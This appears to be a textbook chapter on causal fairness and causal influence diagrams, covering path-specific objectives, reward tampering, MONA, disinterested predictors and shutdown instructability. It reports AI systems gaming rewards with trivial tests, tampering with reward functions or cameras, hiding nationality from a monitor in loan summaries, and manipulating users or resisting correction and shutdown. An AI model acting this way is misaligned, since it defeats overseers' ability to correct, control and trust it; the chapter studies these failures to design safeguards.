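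### Whether race or sex can be a node

All the causal definitions require imagining a change in a person's race or sex while the model's mechanisms stay the same. Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected to this in a 2018 article on racial discrimination, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the objection to machine learning. They dispute modularity, the assumption that each mechanism in a causal model can be altered without disturbing the others. Drawing a node for sex assumes that sex is a separate trait that causes social facts, such as which departments people choose. They argue that many of these effects are instead part of what sex is as a social status. If so, the direct effect of sex cannot be separated from its effect through department. They recommend agreeing on a diagram of what constitutes a social group before arguing about what is fair to it.

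One answer replaces race with the perception of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that such discrimination is an effect of perceived race, which an experimenter can manipulate. The corresponding intervention for a program, editing an input, is well defined but tests only what the program does with that input. The grade predictor responds to race through the high school a person would have attended, and editing an application form would not reveal this.

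*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) defends the claim that race itself is a cause, using two models at different levels of detail. Its analogy is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, it is true both that it pecked because the object was crimson and that it pecked because the object was red. A function called an alignment maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The coarse model is a legitimate abstraction if changing crimson to cyan in the detailed model has the same effect on pecking as changing red to blue in the coarse one. Similarly, race is a coarse variable, and its constituents, such as ancestry, names and social norms, are detailed ones. Intervening on race means changing some of its constituents, so the fact that nobody can change race while leaving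 all of them alone is no objection to treating race as a cause.

This answers the claim that causal models of discrimination are incoherent, but it shifts the disagreement to the choice of alignment. Mossé and colleagues accept that different alignments give different verdicts and that choosing between them takes moral as well as empirical argument. Suppose a program marks down graduates of Howard University, a historically Black institution. If attending Howard partly constitutes race, the program discriminates directly. If attending Howard is an effect of race, the program discriminates along an indirect path, which someone may then label fair.

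The position paper *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) argues that causal definitions of fairness are too narrow because they start by varying one attribute of one individual, and the social determinants of injustice are not features of any individual. A modeller can add a node for such a determinant, but a test that only changes a person's race will not show whether the determinant itself is unjust.

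### What causal fairness costs

Nilforoshan and colleagues accept the causal models and study a college that follows the fairness definitions and can admit a fixed share of its applicants. Each decision-maker values an applicant at the probability that the applicant would graduate if admitted, plus a bonus λ ≥ 0 for members of an under-represented group. Decision-makers may disagree about λ. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, is *strongly Pareto dominated*, which means that there is another policy with the same number of places that all of these decision-makers would prefer. In a simulation with 100,000 hypothetical applicants, the preferred policies led to more graduates and more students from the under-represented group.

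The proof uses the fact that every efficient policy admits everyone above some utility threshold, which may differ between groups. A fairness condition links these thresholds, so a policy can be both fair and efficient only if the distribution of applicants satisfies an exact equation. "Almost every" means that distributions satisfying this equation are as exceptional as a randomly drawn number that is exactly one half. The theorem requires utilities to vary continuously, and it does not establish how large the loss is.

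Sometimes the loss is nearly total. In the two-coin example, let d(x, a) be the probability of selecting someone in group a with feature x. Everyone in group 0 would have had X = 1 if they had been in group 1, so counterfactual fairness requires both d(0, 0) and d(1, 0) to equal d(1, 1). The only fair policy is a lottery with the same odds for everyone, which lowers accuracy from 0.75 to 0.5. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this happens generally when people with any one combination of observed features might have had any other combination if they had been in another group. If the college also knows applicants' ages, and race does not affect age, a fair policy may select by age but nothing else.

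The theorem about lotteries fails if race shifts everyone's test score by the same amount, c, because thresholds that differ by c between the groups are then counterfactually fair. The averaged score for law-school applicants depends on a similar assumption, since the program can calculate it only if the model determines what each applicant would have scored in the other group. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect effects this regular to be rare, and they are probably right about something as complicated as the effect of race on test scores.

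Silva replies that the definition applies to predictions, not decisions. A college can make counterfactually fair predictions and then apply other rules, such as a minimum intake of students from a particular background. He admits that the original paper's abstract blurred this distinction. The drawback remains, however, because predictions that discard information still lead to less informed decisions.

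*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the trade-off between fairness and accuracy disappears if one measures accuracy in an unbiased population. This argument works well when the recorded outcomes are themselves prejudiced, as with the human reviewers' scores, but it is weaker when the outcome is graduation or loan repayment, since these have real consequences for the person. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) concludes from its own causal analysis that fairness and utility almost always trade off.

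Silva accepts that the risks are real. He describes a business owner who is less likely to repay a loan because the community is prejudiced, and asks why the applicant should bear all of the burden. Governments or charities could cover part of the lender's risk. On this view, it is better to accept some loss of utility than to treat an unjust outcome as inevitable. People who regard equal treatment as a right may find that convincing. The theorem is more awkward for anyone who adopted causal fairness to help a disadvantaged group, because that group can end up with fewer places.

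Causal fairness criteria can also be too weak. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) describes an employer who wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers. That number depends on the quality of an employee's work, Q, and on hours worked, W, which parental leave reduces. The hiring program uses only the application, and future leave has no effect on an application that the person has already written. With parental leave as the sensitive attribute, every policy is therefore counterfactually fair, including one that uses age and gender to predict who will take leave and rejects those applicants.

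Jørgensen and colleagues would instead test the utility function. Their test starts from the essential features, the facts that would be a legitimate basis for the decision, which here means the quality of work. The utility function is unfair if the sensitive attribute would have positive value of information for someone who already knew those features. Parental leave would have such value here because it helps predict hours. They propose replacing W with W − E[W | S], where S is parental leave, so that the employer compares a person's hours with the average for people who take the same leave. Predicting who will take leave then no longer raises the program's expected utility. Choosing the essential features takes the same sort of ethical judgement as labelling paths, but nobody has to imagine a person with a different race or sex.

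### Disagreement about the graph

The grade predictor has no incentive to respond to gender because the example assumes that gender affects nothing except possibly the prediction. If gender also influences which high school people attend, a directed path runs from gender through school to the prediction, and the graph admits a response incentive on gender. The same applicant data may be compatible with both graphs.

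Counterfactual fairness requires more than a graph. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that one must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one closer to the actual world than another. The functions in a structural causal model determine both, but, as with the two models of the lawn, no experiment can distinguish some sets of functions from others. Silva agrees and quotes the original paper's warning that such models are conjectures. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2018 review by Loftus and colleagues, defends them by arguing that intuitive notions of fairness already contain causal assumptions, which a model makes explicit.

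Recent work tries to use weaker assumptions. *FairPFN* (2025) describes how Plečko and Bareinboim sort variables into a few broad roles in a standard fairness model to avoid specifying the full causal model. They measure direct, indirect and spurious effects, where a spurious effect is a difference that arises from factors associated with the attribute, not from the attribute itself. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies the same division to reoffending risk scores, treating prior records as the indirect route from race to score. Partial identification means calculating the range of values compatible with the data, as with the lawn's counterfactual probability of between 0.9 and 1. If the whole range is above zero, the auditor can report an effect without knowing the functions.

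The graphical criteria for incentives can be applied without specifying the functions that relate the variables, so a dispute about how they apply concerns only the arrows. A designer can apply the relevant criterion to each proposed graph. If every graph rules out a response incentive on the sensitive attribute, the parties can accept that conclusion even if they still disagree about the graph.

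## Changing an objective to remove an incentive

An instrumental control incentive (ICI) on a variable requires a directed path from the decision through that variable to utility, so a designer can remove the incentive by removing the path. If the system makes only one decision, the designer has to do this by changing the objective. Giving the system less information would not remove the path, because it only removes links into the decision, and the path starts at the decision.

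A company cannot stop users with polarised opinions from clicking more, but it can train its recommender on a score other than the number of clicks. *Agent Incentives* proposes learning a model of each user's preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the system for the clicks that this model predicts. The posts may still change users' opinions, but those changes do not increase the system's reward.

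### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this idea. A path-specific objective credits the agent only for effects along chosen causal paths. For a single decision, the designer builds it in three steps.

1. *Choose the variable that the system should not use as a means.* Here it is the user's opinion, O.
2. *Choose a default decision and find the value the variable would take under it.* With ordinary posts (D = 0) as the default, the opinion stays at 0.
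3. *Score each decision as if the variable had kept that value.* The decision has its usual effects on everything else.

If d̄ is the default, the system chooses the decision d that maximises E[U_{d, O_d̄}], the expected number of clicks if it chose d but the opinion were what it would have been under d̄. U_{d, O_d̄} is again a nested counterfactual.

In the original model, where U = 2 + 3O − D and O = D, ordinary posts now score 2 and polarising posts score 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, so the system stops polarising its users. The true number of clicks falls from 4 to 2. The company has to accept this loss, since the extra clicks came from changing people's opinions.

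In the model that the system now optimises, O has the same value whatever the system decides, so no directed path leads from D to O. By the criterion for ICIs, there is therefore no ICI on the opinion. Posts still influence opinions in the real world, but that influence no longer affects the score.

The choice of default made no difference to the decision in this example. If polarising posts were the default, the opinion would count as 1 for both decisions, and the scores would be 5 for ordinary posts and 4 for polarising ones. But suppose U = 2 + 2OD, so that polarised users click more only on polarising posts. With ordinary posts as the default, both decisions score 2, and the system has no reason to prefer either. If polarising posts are the default, they score 4 and ordinary posts score 2, so a company that already polarises its users and takes its current practice as the default will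 continue to polarise them.

Farquhar and colleagues compare three ways of setting the default value. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy that the designer trusts. A designer who cannot simulate the whole system can instead use a rule for how the variable tends to change on its own, or hold the variable at its present value. With any of these methods, the default value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

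When an agent acts repeatedly, the designer has more arrows to remove. A recommendation might change someone's opinions only indirectly, by making them visit the site more often. Farquhar and colleagues therefore divide the state of the world into a delicate part, which the agent should not use, and a robust part, which it may. They remove the arrows that run from the agent's actions and the robust states into later delicate states. They also fill in the agent's later actions using the policy it currently expects to follow, so that each action becomes a single decision. Beyond one time-step, experiments alone cannot identify the resulting effects, so Farquhar and colleagues compute them in simulation.

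In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective is scored as if the person stayed on the path, so it takes the long way and earns 1.

If the person is already in the river, the default value changes to match, and the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. It then earned 1.43 on average. They count this flexibility as an advantage, because by then refusing the short way would not help the person. But the agent also has no reason to pull the person out, since the objective removes both helpful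 and harmful reasons to influence the variable.

### When the variable moves anyway

Now let U = 2 + 3O + D, so that polarising posts are more popular in themselves and also make users click more later. With the opinion held at 0, ordinary posts score 2 and polarising posts score 3. The system chooses polarising posts, the real opinion moves to 1, and the company gets 6 clicks. The training worked as intended, because the system chose these posts for their own popularity. In Carey's terms, the ICI is gone but an impact incentive remains.

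Farquhar and colleagues use three properties to describe when their method is needed and when it is safe.

- A variable is *subtle* if it is hard to specify a reward for it. There may be no ethical ranking of its values, as with political beliefs, or the law may forbid rewarding it, as with the market price of an asset that the agent trades.
- It is *manipulable* if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm.
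- It is *stable* if influence that nobody aims at it is unlikely to do harm.

Subtlety and manipulability are reasons to use a path-specific objective, but stability makes the result safe, and the opinion is not stable in the model with U = 2 + 3O + D. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable variable to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already live with influences that pull in many directions. They also admit that stability is hard to prove, and that their method would fail if the content a user found most interesting were also the most likely to radicalise them. This is a serious weakness for recommender systems in particular.

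The designer must also find every unwanted path. If polarising posts change users' opinions and also make them angry, and angry users click more, a score that holds only opinions fixed still rewards the system for making users angry.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a recommender simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike published in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on a recommendation become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. Small neural networks learn to predict clicks, and every ten steps the most successful networks replace the least successful. This replacement rewards networks for making their users more predictable. The path-specific versions change only the score used in this replacement, which they calculate as if users' preferences had followed the default.

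Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, all three ways of setting the default reduced the drift in users' preferences, with the simulated trusted policy doing slightly better than the other two. The networks predicted clicks about as accurately as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted, and they did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because the simulation makes users grow to like the topics they are shown. Accurate predictions sped up the drift, since an accurate system shows people the same topics more often. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves the networks to a different group of users at every step, reduced drift at first but increased it later, once the networks had become more accurate. The experiment confirms that the method removes some of the influence and that the rest can be substantial. The users were simulated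 with a few lines of code, so the results are weak evidence of how stable real preferences are.

### Penalising change

A designer worried about the remaining drift could subtract a penalty from the score whenever the opinion changes. Several researchers have proposed impact penalties, which discourage an agent from changing parts of its environment for any reason. Let the penalty be λ if the opinion moves from 0 to 1. The table compares the decisions under the three objectives.

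| Clicks (with O = D) | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective, default O = 0 | Impact penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3O − D | polarises (4 against 2) | does not polarise (1 against 2) | does not polarise if λ > 2 |
| 2 + D | polarises (3 against 2) | polarises (3 against 2) | does not polarise if λ > 1 |
| 2 + 3O + D | polarises (6 against 2) | polarises (3 against 2) | does not polarise if λ > 4 |

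A large enough penalty prevents the change in every row, including the two where a path-specific objective fails. But the designer has to choose the size of the penalty, and the size needed depends on how much the system gains from the change.

The greater difficulty is that a penalty adds an arrow from the opinion to the system's utility, which gives the system an incentive to control the opinion. Suppose a user is changing their mind after reading a book, and their opinion will move from 0 to 1 unless the system intervenes. Ordinary posts get 2 clicks, while posts that argue against the book get 1 click and keep the opinion at 0. With a penalty of λ for any departure from 0, ordinary posts score 2 − λ and the counter-arguments score 1. If λ is greater than 1, the system will show the counter-arguments and prevent the user from changing their mind. A path-specific objective holds the opinion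 fixed in the calculation, so ordinary posts score 2, the counter-arguments score 1, and the system shows ordinary posts and lets the opinion change.

The designer can improve the penalty by comparing the user's opinion with what it would have been under ordinary posts, instead of with the user's original opinion. The system then has no incentive to argue against the book, but it still has an incentive to hide an accurate article that would change the user's mind.

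An impact penalty therefore suits a variable that the designer can measure and does not want the system to change for any reason, such as the water level in a reservoir. A path-specific objective suits a variable that ought to be free to change, where the main danger is that the system will push it in whichever direction scores better on its objective. Neither method works well if the variable is unstable and also free to change for good reasons, as opinions may be. Combining them would restore the incentive that the path-specific objective removed.

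### Tampering with the reward

A system can also earn more by changing how the reward is calculated. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this with causal influence diagrams in which the reward function is itself a node. In many systems, that function is a program running on a nearby computer, and the agent's actions may be able to affect it. Three kinds of path then lead from an action to a later reward:

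- action → state of the world → reward, which is how the agent is supposed to earn it;
- action → reward function → reward, which is *reward function tampering*;
- action → sensor → observation → reward, which is *input tampering*.

Reward function tampering includes rewriting the program that calculates the reward and manipulating the people whose feedback trains that program. A self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug to appear to have reached its destination has tampered with the reward function's input, but the function itself still works as written.

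Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially gives +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects these values. The agent can also switch the values itself by stepping on two special tiles. With two rocks and one diamond, an agent that gets corrected and delivers the diamond earns 1 at each step from then on, while an agent that sets both values to +1 and delivers everything earns 3. The second strategy is therefore optimal for an ordinary reinforcement learner.

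One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is to score all future states with the *current* reward function. This removes the arrow from later reward functions to the rewards the agent is now maximising, so the agent gains nothing directly by changing its reward function. In terms of path-specific objectives, the designer holds the reward function at its present value.

An indirect path can remain, however, because the agent's later actions will depend on whichever reward function it has by then:

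action → later reward function → later action → state of the world → reward.

An agent that takes this path into account has a reason to protect its current reward function. In the example, it avoids the user, leaves the tiles alone and gathers rocks. To remove this path too, the designer can make the agent plan as if it would choose all its future actions by its current reward function, even though it will follow the new one after an update. Such an agent neither seeks nor avoids correction. In the example, it lets the user correct it and then gathers diamonds. The same idea appears in methods for shutdown. However, such an agent will not protect its reward function from accidents either.

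Another approach makes the reward depend on something the agent cannot influence. The agent can treat the user's true wishes as a hidden variable and everything the user says or does as evidence about it. Alternatively, it can maximise the reward function that the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed some safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. In both cases, the agent's only remaining reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it could include forcefully interrogating the user. Treating wishes as hidden also requires the designer to specify how the user's behaviour relates to them, and if the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

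None of these changes prevents input tampering. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares and can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over its own camera. Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs rather than its raw observations. An agent that knows it has covered its camera still believes that the goal area is empty. But the agent could then tamper with the model that produces its beliefs, so the designer again has to make it plan as if that model would not change. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly.

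| Design | What it does to the unwanted path | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, anticipating later changes | removes later reward function → reward | a reason to resist correction |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | also removes later reward function → later action in the agent's planning | no protection against accidental changes |
| User's wishes as a hidden variable | makes the reward depend on wishes that the agent cannot affect | a reason to seek information, and dependence on a correct model of the user |
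| Reward function the user would have reached under a safe policy | replaces the actual reward function with one that the agent cannot affect | a reason to seek information, and heavy computation |
| Reward based on beliefs | replaces observation → reward with belief → reward | a need to interpret beliefs and keep their format stable |

Everitt, Carey and colleagues observe in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that researchers developed these remedies without formal causal analysis, yet all of them work by cutting causal links. Drawing the diagrams also revealed assumptions that are easy to miss. For example, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the reward function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The diagrams cover only tampering. An agent that leaves its reward function and sensors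 alone can still do harm if the reward function poorly describes what people want.

### Cutting off later rewards

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the paths from an action to later rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses each action to maximise the immediate reward plus the rewards it expects later. MONA trains the agent to maximise only the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's rating of how useful the action seems for the future. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

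Farquhar and colleagues draw an influence diagram with no arrows from later states and rewards to the agent's current objective. They use the criterion for instrumental control incentives (ICIs) to prove that this agent has no incentive to control those states and rewards, whereas an ordinary learner may have an incentive to control all of them. The diagram still has a path from the action to the overseer's approval, so the agent may still have a reason to mislead the overseer.

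They compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In two of these, the model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, and both kinds of training used the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step could influence what the model learned to do in the first.

In a programming task, the model first wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which were easy to pass. It scored well on its own tests and badly on a hidden set of better ones. The MONA models earned less reward during training but did better on the hidden tests. The comparison used ten runs of each method.

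The loan task resembles the problem of indirect discrimination. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The unwanted path was therefore

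nationality → summary → decision → reward.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. Given identical finances (an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113), it described a Welsh applicant as having a very low debt-to-income ratio and an English one as having very little disposable income. A second model that monitored the summaries for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

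A further experiment on loans supports the causal explanation. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with an automatic approval score. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used its loan decision as the score. The model being trained then learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, even though its training was still short-sighted. Approval now depended on the actual consequences of the summary, which restored the causal path that MONA is meant to cut. MONA therefore requires the overseer to base approval on predicted consequences rather than observed ones.

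The third setting was a grid in which the agent received a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected this, so an agent could score twice by first obstructing the camera with another block. Obstructing the camera is a form of input tampering. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, while an agent trained with MONA pushed in a single block and stopped. When the experimenters made the approval scores less accurate, the MONA agent had to plan further ahead to do the task, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of planning horizons.

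MONA does not prevent harm that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA also would not stop the recommender in the original example from polarising users, because the posts, the change of opinion and the clicks all belong to one decision. It would help if the posts polarised users today and the additional clicks came next month. MONA also reduces performance, because the agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert players in 2016. They present MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer follow, and do not recommend it for current systems.

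### Predictors without a stake in the outcome

A system that only makes predictions may also have a reason to influence the world. If people act on its forecasts and its training rewards it for forecasts that come true, there is a path

forecast → people's actions → outcome → training score.

The system could then improve its score by making forecasts that bring about predictable outcomes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to remove this path by training a predictor on a fixed set of data and never scoring it on what happens after anyone uses its predictions. Later observations may go into the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary evidence about the world.

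The analysis uses structural causal models instead of influence diagrams. The predictor still has to forecast the effects of its published forecasts, so the model represents publication as an intervention. The predictor can then predict what would follow from publishing a given number without having been rewarded in training for the result.

Bengio and colleagues call training *consequence-invariant* if swapping future outcomes that are interchangeable according to the system's prior knowledge would not change how it proceeds. To illustrate the corresponding property of a predictor, they use a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The probability that it moves up equals whatever the predictor announces, as long as this is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor could drive the number towards 5 by announcing 3/4 whenever the number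 is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above 5.

Consequence-invariance rules out the predictor that aims for 5. The situation looks the same if one swaps up with down and positive with negative numbers, so any upward push at 3 has to come with an equal downward push at −3, and this predictor pushes upwards at both. But a predictor that drives the number towards 0 from both sides is still consequence-invariant, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The protection depends on the symmetries of the situation, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many symmetries a realistic one would have.

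They also give a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would carry too high a risk of serious harm even with safeguards in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues define R by grouping randomly initialised predictors by their score on the training objective and taking the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. With invented values of one in a million for R and 1,000 for C, the probability would be at most one in a thousand. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards those errors. The bound therefore depends on these arguments rather than on measurements. The theorem assumes a limit on C, which consequence-invariance makes more plausible but does not prove.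 The method for preparing the training data is also only a list of requirements so far.

As with path-specific objectives, a predictor with no incentive to influence the world can still influence it. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a separate check, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that publishing it would raise the risk of harm too much compared with saying nothing. Unlike an impact penalty, this check is not part of the training objective, so it does not give the predictor an incentive to control anything. However, it relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm and would fail if they were consistently too low.

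## Shutdown, deception and hidden knowledge in influence diagrams

After a designer removes a system's incentive to manipulate users, the system may still ignore a command to stop, mislead people for some other reason, or withhold what it knows. Researchers have used influence diagrams to define deception, honesty and control over shutdown. All three depend on what another party knows, wants or does, so researchers can determine less about them from the graph than they can about a single incentive.

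### A model of shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a chatbot that its designers train to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user (M = 1) or not (M = 0). It then sees the user's request H, where H = 0 asks it to shut down, and decides whether to continue (O = 1) or stop (O = 0). A fair coin L determines whether the user values the conversation (L = 1) or not (L = 0). The functions are

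H = M XOR L, S = O, U = S(2L − 1).

An unmanipulated user asks for what they want, and a manipulated user asks for the opposite. S = 0 means the system has shut down. U is the user's utility, not the chatbot's reward. It is 1 if a conversation the user values continues, −1 if an unwanted one continues, and 0 after a shutdown.

Carey and Everitt define a shutdown problem as any such model with one agent, two decisions and a directed path

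first decision → request → second decision → shutdown → the overseer's utility.

The model separates the decision to stop from the shutdown itself, S, because an agent may be unable to carry out its decision. For example, if it has built other agents that keep running, S is not 0 until those stop too.

They call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

- *Obedience:* P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. If the request is to shut down, the system is certain to do so. The intervention do(H=0) extends this to situations in which the overseer would not actually make the request.
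- *Vigilance:* if E[U | pa_H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa_H], then H = 0. Here pa_H is what the overseer's request depends on, such as what they observe. The overseer asks for a shutdown whenever the system's policy would otherwise leave them worse off, in expectation, than a shutdown would.
- *Caution:* E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting down would leave the overseer no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of 0.

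Together these guarantee that the overseer's expected utility is at least 0. The argument below is slightly shorter than the published proof.

1. Suppose that in some situation the policy leaves the overseer worse off than a shutdown would.
2. By vigilance, the overseer requests a shutdown in that situation. By obedience, the system shuts down.
3. The overseer then gets exactly the utility of a shutdown, which contradicts step 1. So there is no such situation.
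4. Averaging over all situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and caution makes the right-hand side at least 0.

The guarantee covers the overseer's average utility. Individual conversations can still go badly, and it offers nothing to third parties.

The guarantee can fail if any one condition does not hold. The last row of the table adds an invented option in which the chatbot takes control of the only copy of the user's medical records. Continuing is then worth −2 to every user, and shutting down −3.

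| First decision | Second decision | Obedient | Overseer vigilant | Cautious | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| does not manipulate | does what the user asks | yes | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| does not manipulate | does the opposite | no | yes | yes | −0.5 |
| manipulates | does what the user asks | yes | no | yes | −0.5 |
| manipulates | does the opposite | no | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| takes the records | does what the user asks | yes | yes | no | −2 |

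In the last row, the chatbot would stop if the user asked, but a sensible user does not ask. Without the requirement of caution, a system could keep running by making itself indispensable.

### Obeying and knowing better

The policy that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what they ask has an average utility of 0.5, the same as the honest policy. The manipulation reverses the user's request and the disobedience reverses it back, so the system stops exactly when the user would want it to. The user counts as vigilant because the definition compares their request with what the system will actually do, and here it will do no harm. Carey and Everitt call such a policy *shutdown aligned*, meaning that it shuts down whenever it needs to, whether or not anyone asks. Shutdown alignment and caution together also guarantee an expected utility of at least 0.

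The two policies differ if the user's values change. Suppose users come to care only about being obeyed, with a utility of 1 if the system does what they ask and −1 if it does not. The policy that manipulates and inverts gets −1 every time, while shutting down regardless of what they ask would average 0. Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that people want correctable systems for this reason and named the property non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it does at least as well as shutdown under every change in the overseer's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. If a policy sometimes disobeys, there is always a possible overseer for whom that disobedience would be arbitrarily bad.

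This result explains why the definition requires certainty, but no one could verify certainty for a real system. The definition also covers less than *corrigibility*, an ideal that Soares and colleagues described in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates correction, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, maintains its safety mechanisms, and builds only other corrigible systems. A shutdown-instructable system may still manipulate people if it does enough good at the same time. In Carey and Everitt's example, a vigilant overseer would have no reason to stop a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

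The graph can show that a system has no reason to obey. Suppose the chatbot's reward is the length of the conversation, which depends only on whether the conversation continues. The request is then connected to the reward only through the chatbot's own decision, so it is a nonrequisite observation and the chatbot has no response incentive on it. If the designers instead reward the chatbot with the user's utility, the user's preference affects both the request and the reward, which makes the request relevant and gives the chatbot a possible reason to obey.

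The graph of a shutdown problem also admits a reason for the system to interfere with the shutdown request. With the policy for the second decision held fixed, the path in the problem's definition runs from the first decision through the request to utility, so the graph meets the criterion for an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the request. Cutting the link from the request to the second decision would remove that path, but the system could then no longer respond to the command. A designer who wants obedience without interference has to change the objective. Whether the overseer is vigilant and the system cautious depends on expected utilities, and therefore on the model's functions.

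### Indifference and learning what the overseer wants

Stuart Armstrong proposed *utility indifference* in 2010, and Soares and colleagues developed it further. The designer specifies a normal reward R_N, a shutdown reward R_S that penalises failing to shut down, and a compensation payment for when the overseer requests a shutdown. The payment is

E[R_N | H=1] − E[R_S | H=0].

The expected total over the two cases is P(H=1) E[R_N | H=1] + P(H=0) E[R_N | H=1], which equals E[R_N | H=1]. The system therefore makes its first decision to maximise its normal reward as if no shutdown request could come, so it does not prepare for one. It may build other agents that cannot be stopped, or neglect a mechanism useful only for shutting down.

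Conditioning on a request is different from setting it, so Carey and Everitt are not quite right to describe such an agent as imagining that it cannot influence the request. Suppose that half of all users would chat for 10 minutes and half for 2, and that a few of each kind ask the chatbot to stop in any case. If the chatbot treats everyone alike, the users who don't ask it to stop average 6 minutes. If it annoys the 2-minute users until they all ask it to stop, the remaining users average 10 minutes, so utility indifference rewards this second policy.

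*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, uses interventions instead. The system maximises

E[R_N | do(H=1)] + E[R_S | do(H=0)].

The system no longer gains by annoying the brief chatters, because do(H=1) keeps everyone in the conversation and the average stays at 6. The second term also gives the system a reason to remain able to shut down and to keep any agents it builds able to shut down. The objective is path-specific and ignores the effect of the first decision on the request, so it removes the instrumental control incentive (ICI) there.

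*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, rewards the system according to the human's utility. The system does not know the human's preferences and has to learn them from the human's behaviour. CIRL therefore aims for shutdown alignment rather than obedience. Carey and Everitt give conditions under which each method succeeds.

| Method | Sufficient conditions | What it then achieves |
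|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Indifference ensures vigilance; the first decision leaves it possible to obey; both requests always have positive probability; shutdown is never harmful on average | Caution, vigilance, and obedience to requests that actually occur |
| Causal indifference | Indifference ensures vigilance and caution; some policy is obedient | All three conditions |
| CIRL | The system knows the human's preferences and observations and controls shutdown; the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown | Shutdown alignment |

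Both indifference methods produce obedience by making the penalty for disobeying large enough, but they assume vigilance and caution. In one of Carey and Everitt's counterexamples, manipulating the operator directly earns the system extra reward and sometimes stops the operator from requesting a shutdown they want. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, worse than if the system had shut down. Under both methods the system chooses to manipulate, because the lost request is a side-effect and neither method prevents side-effects. Path-specific objectives do not prevent them either.

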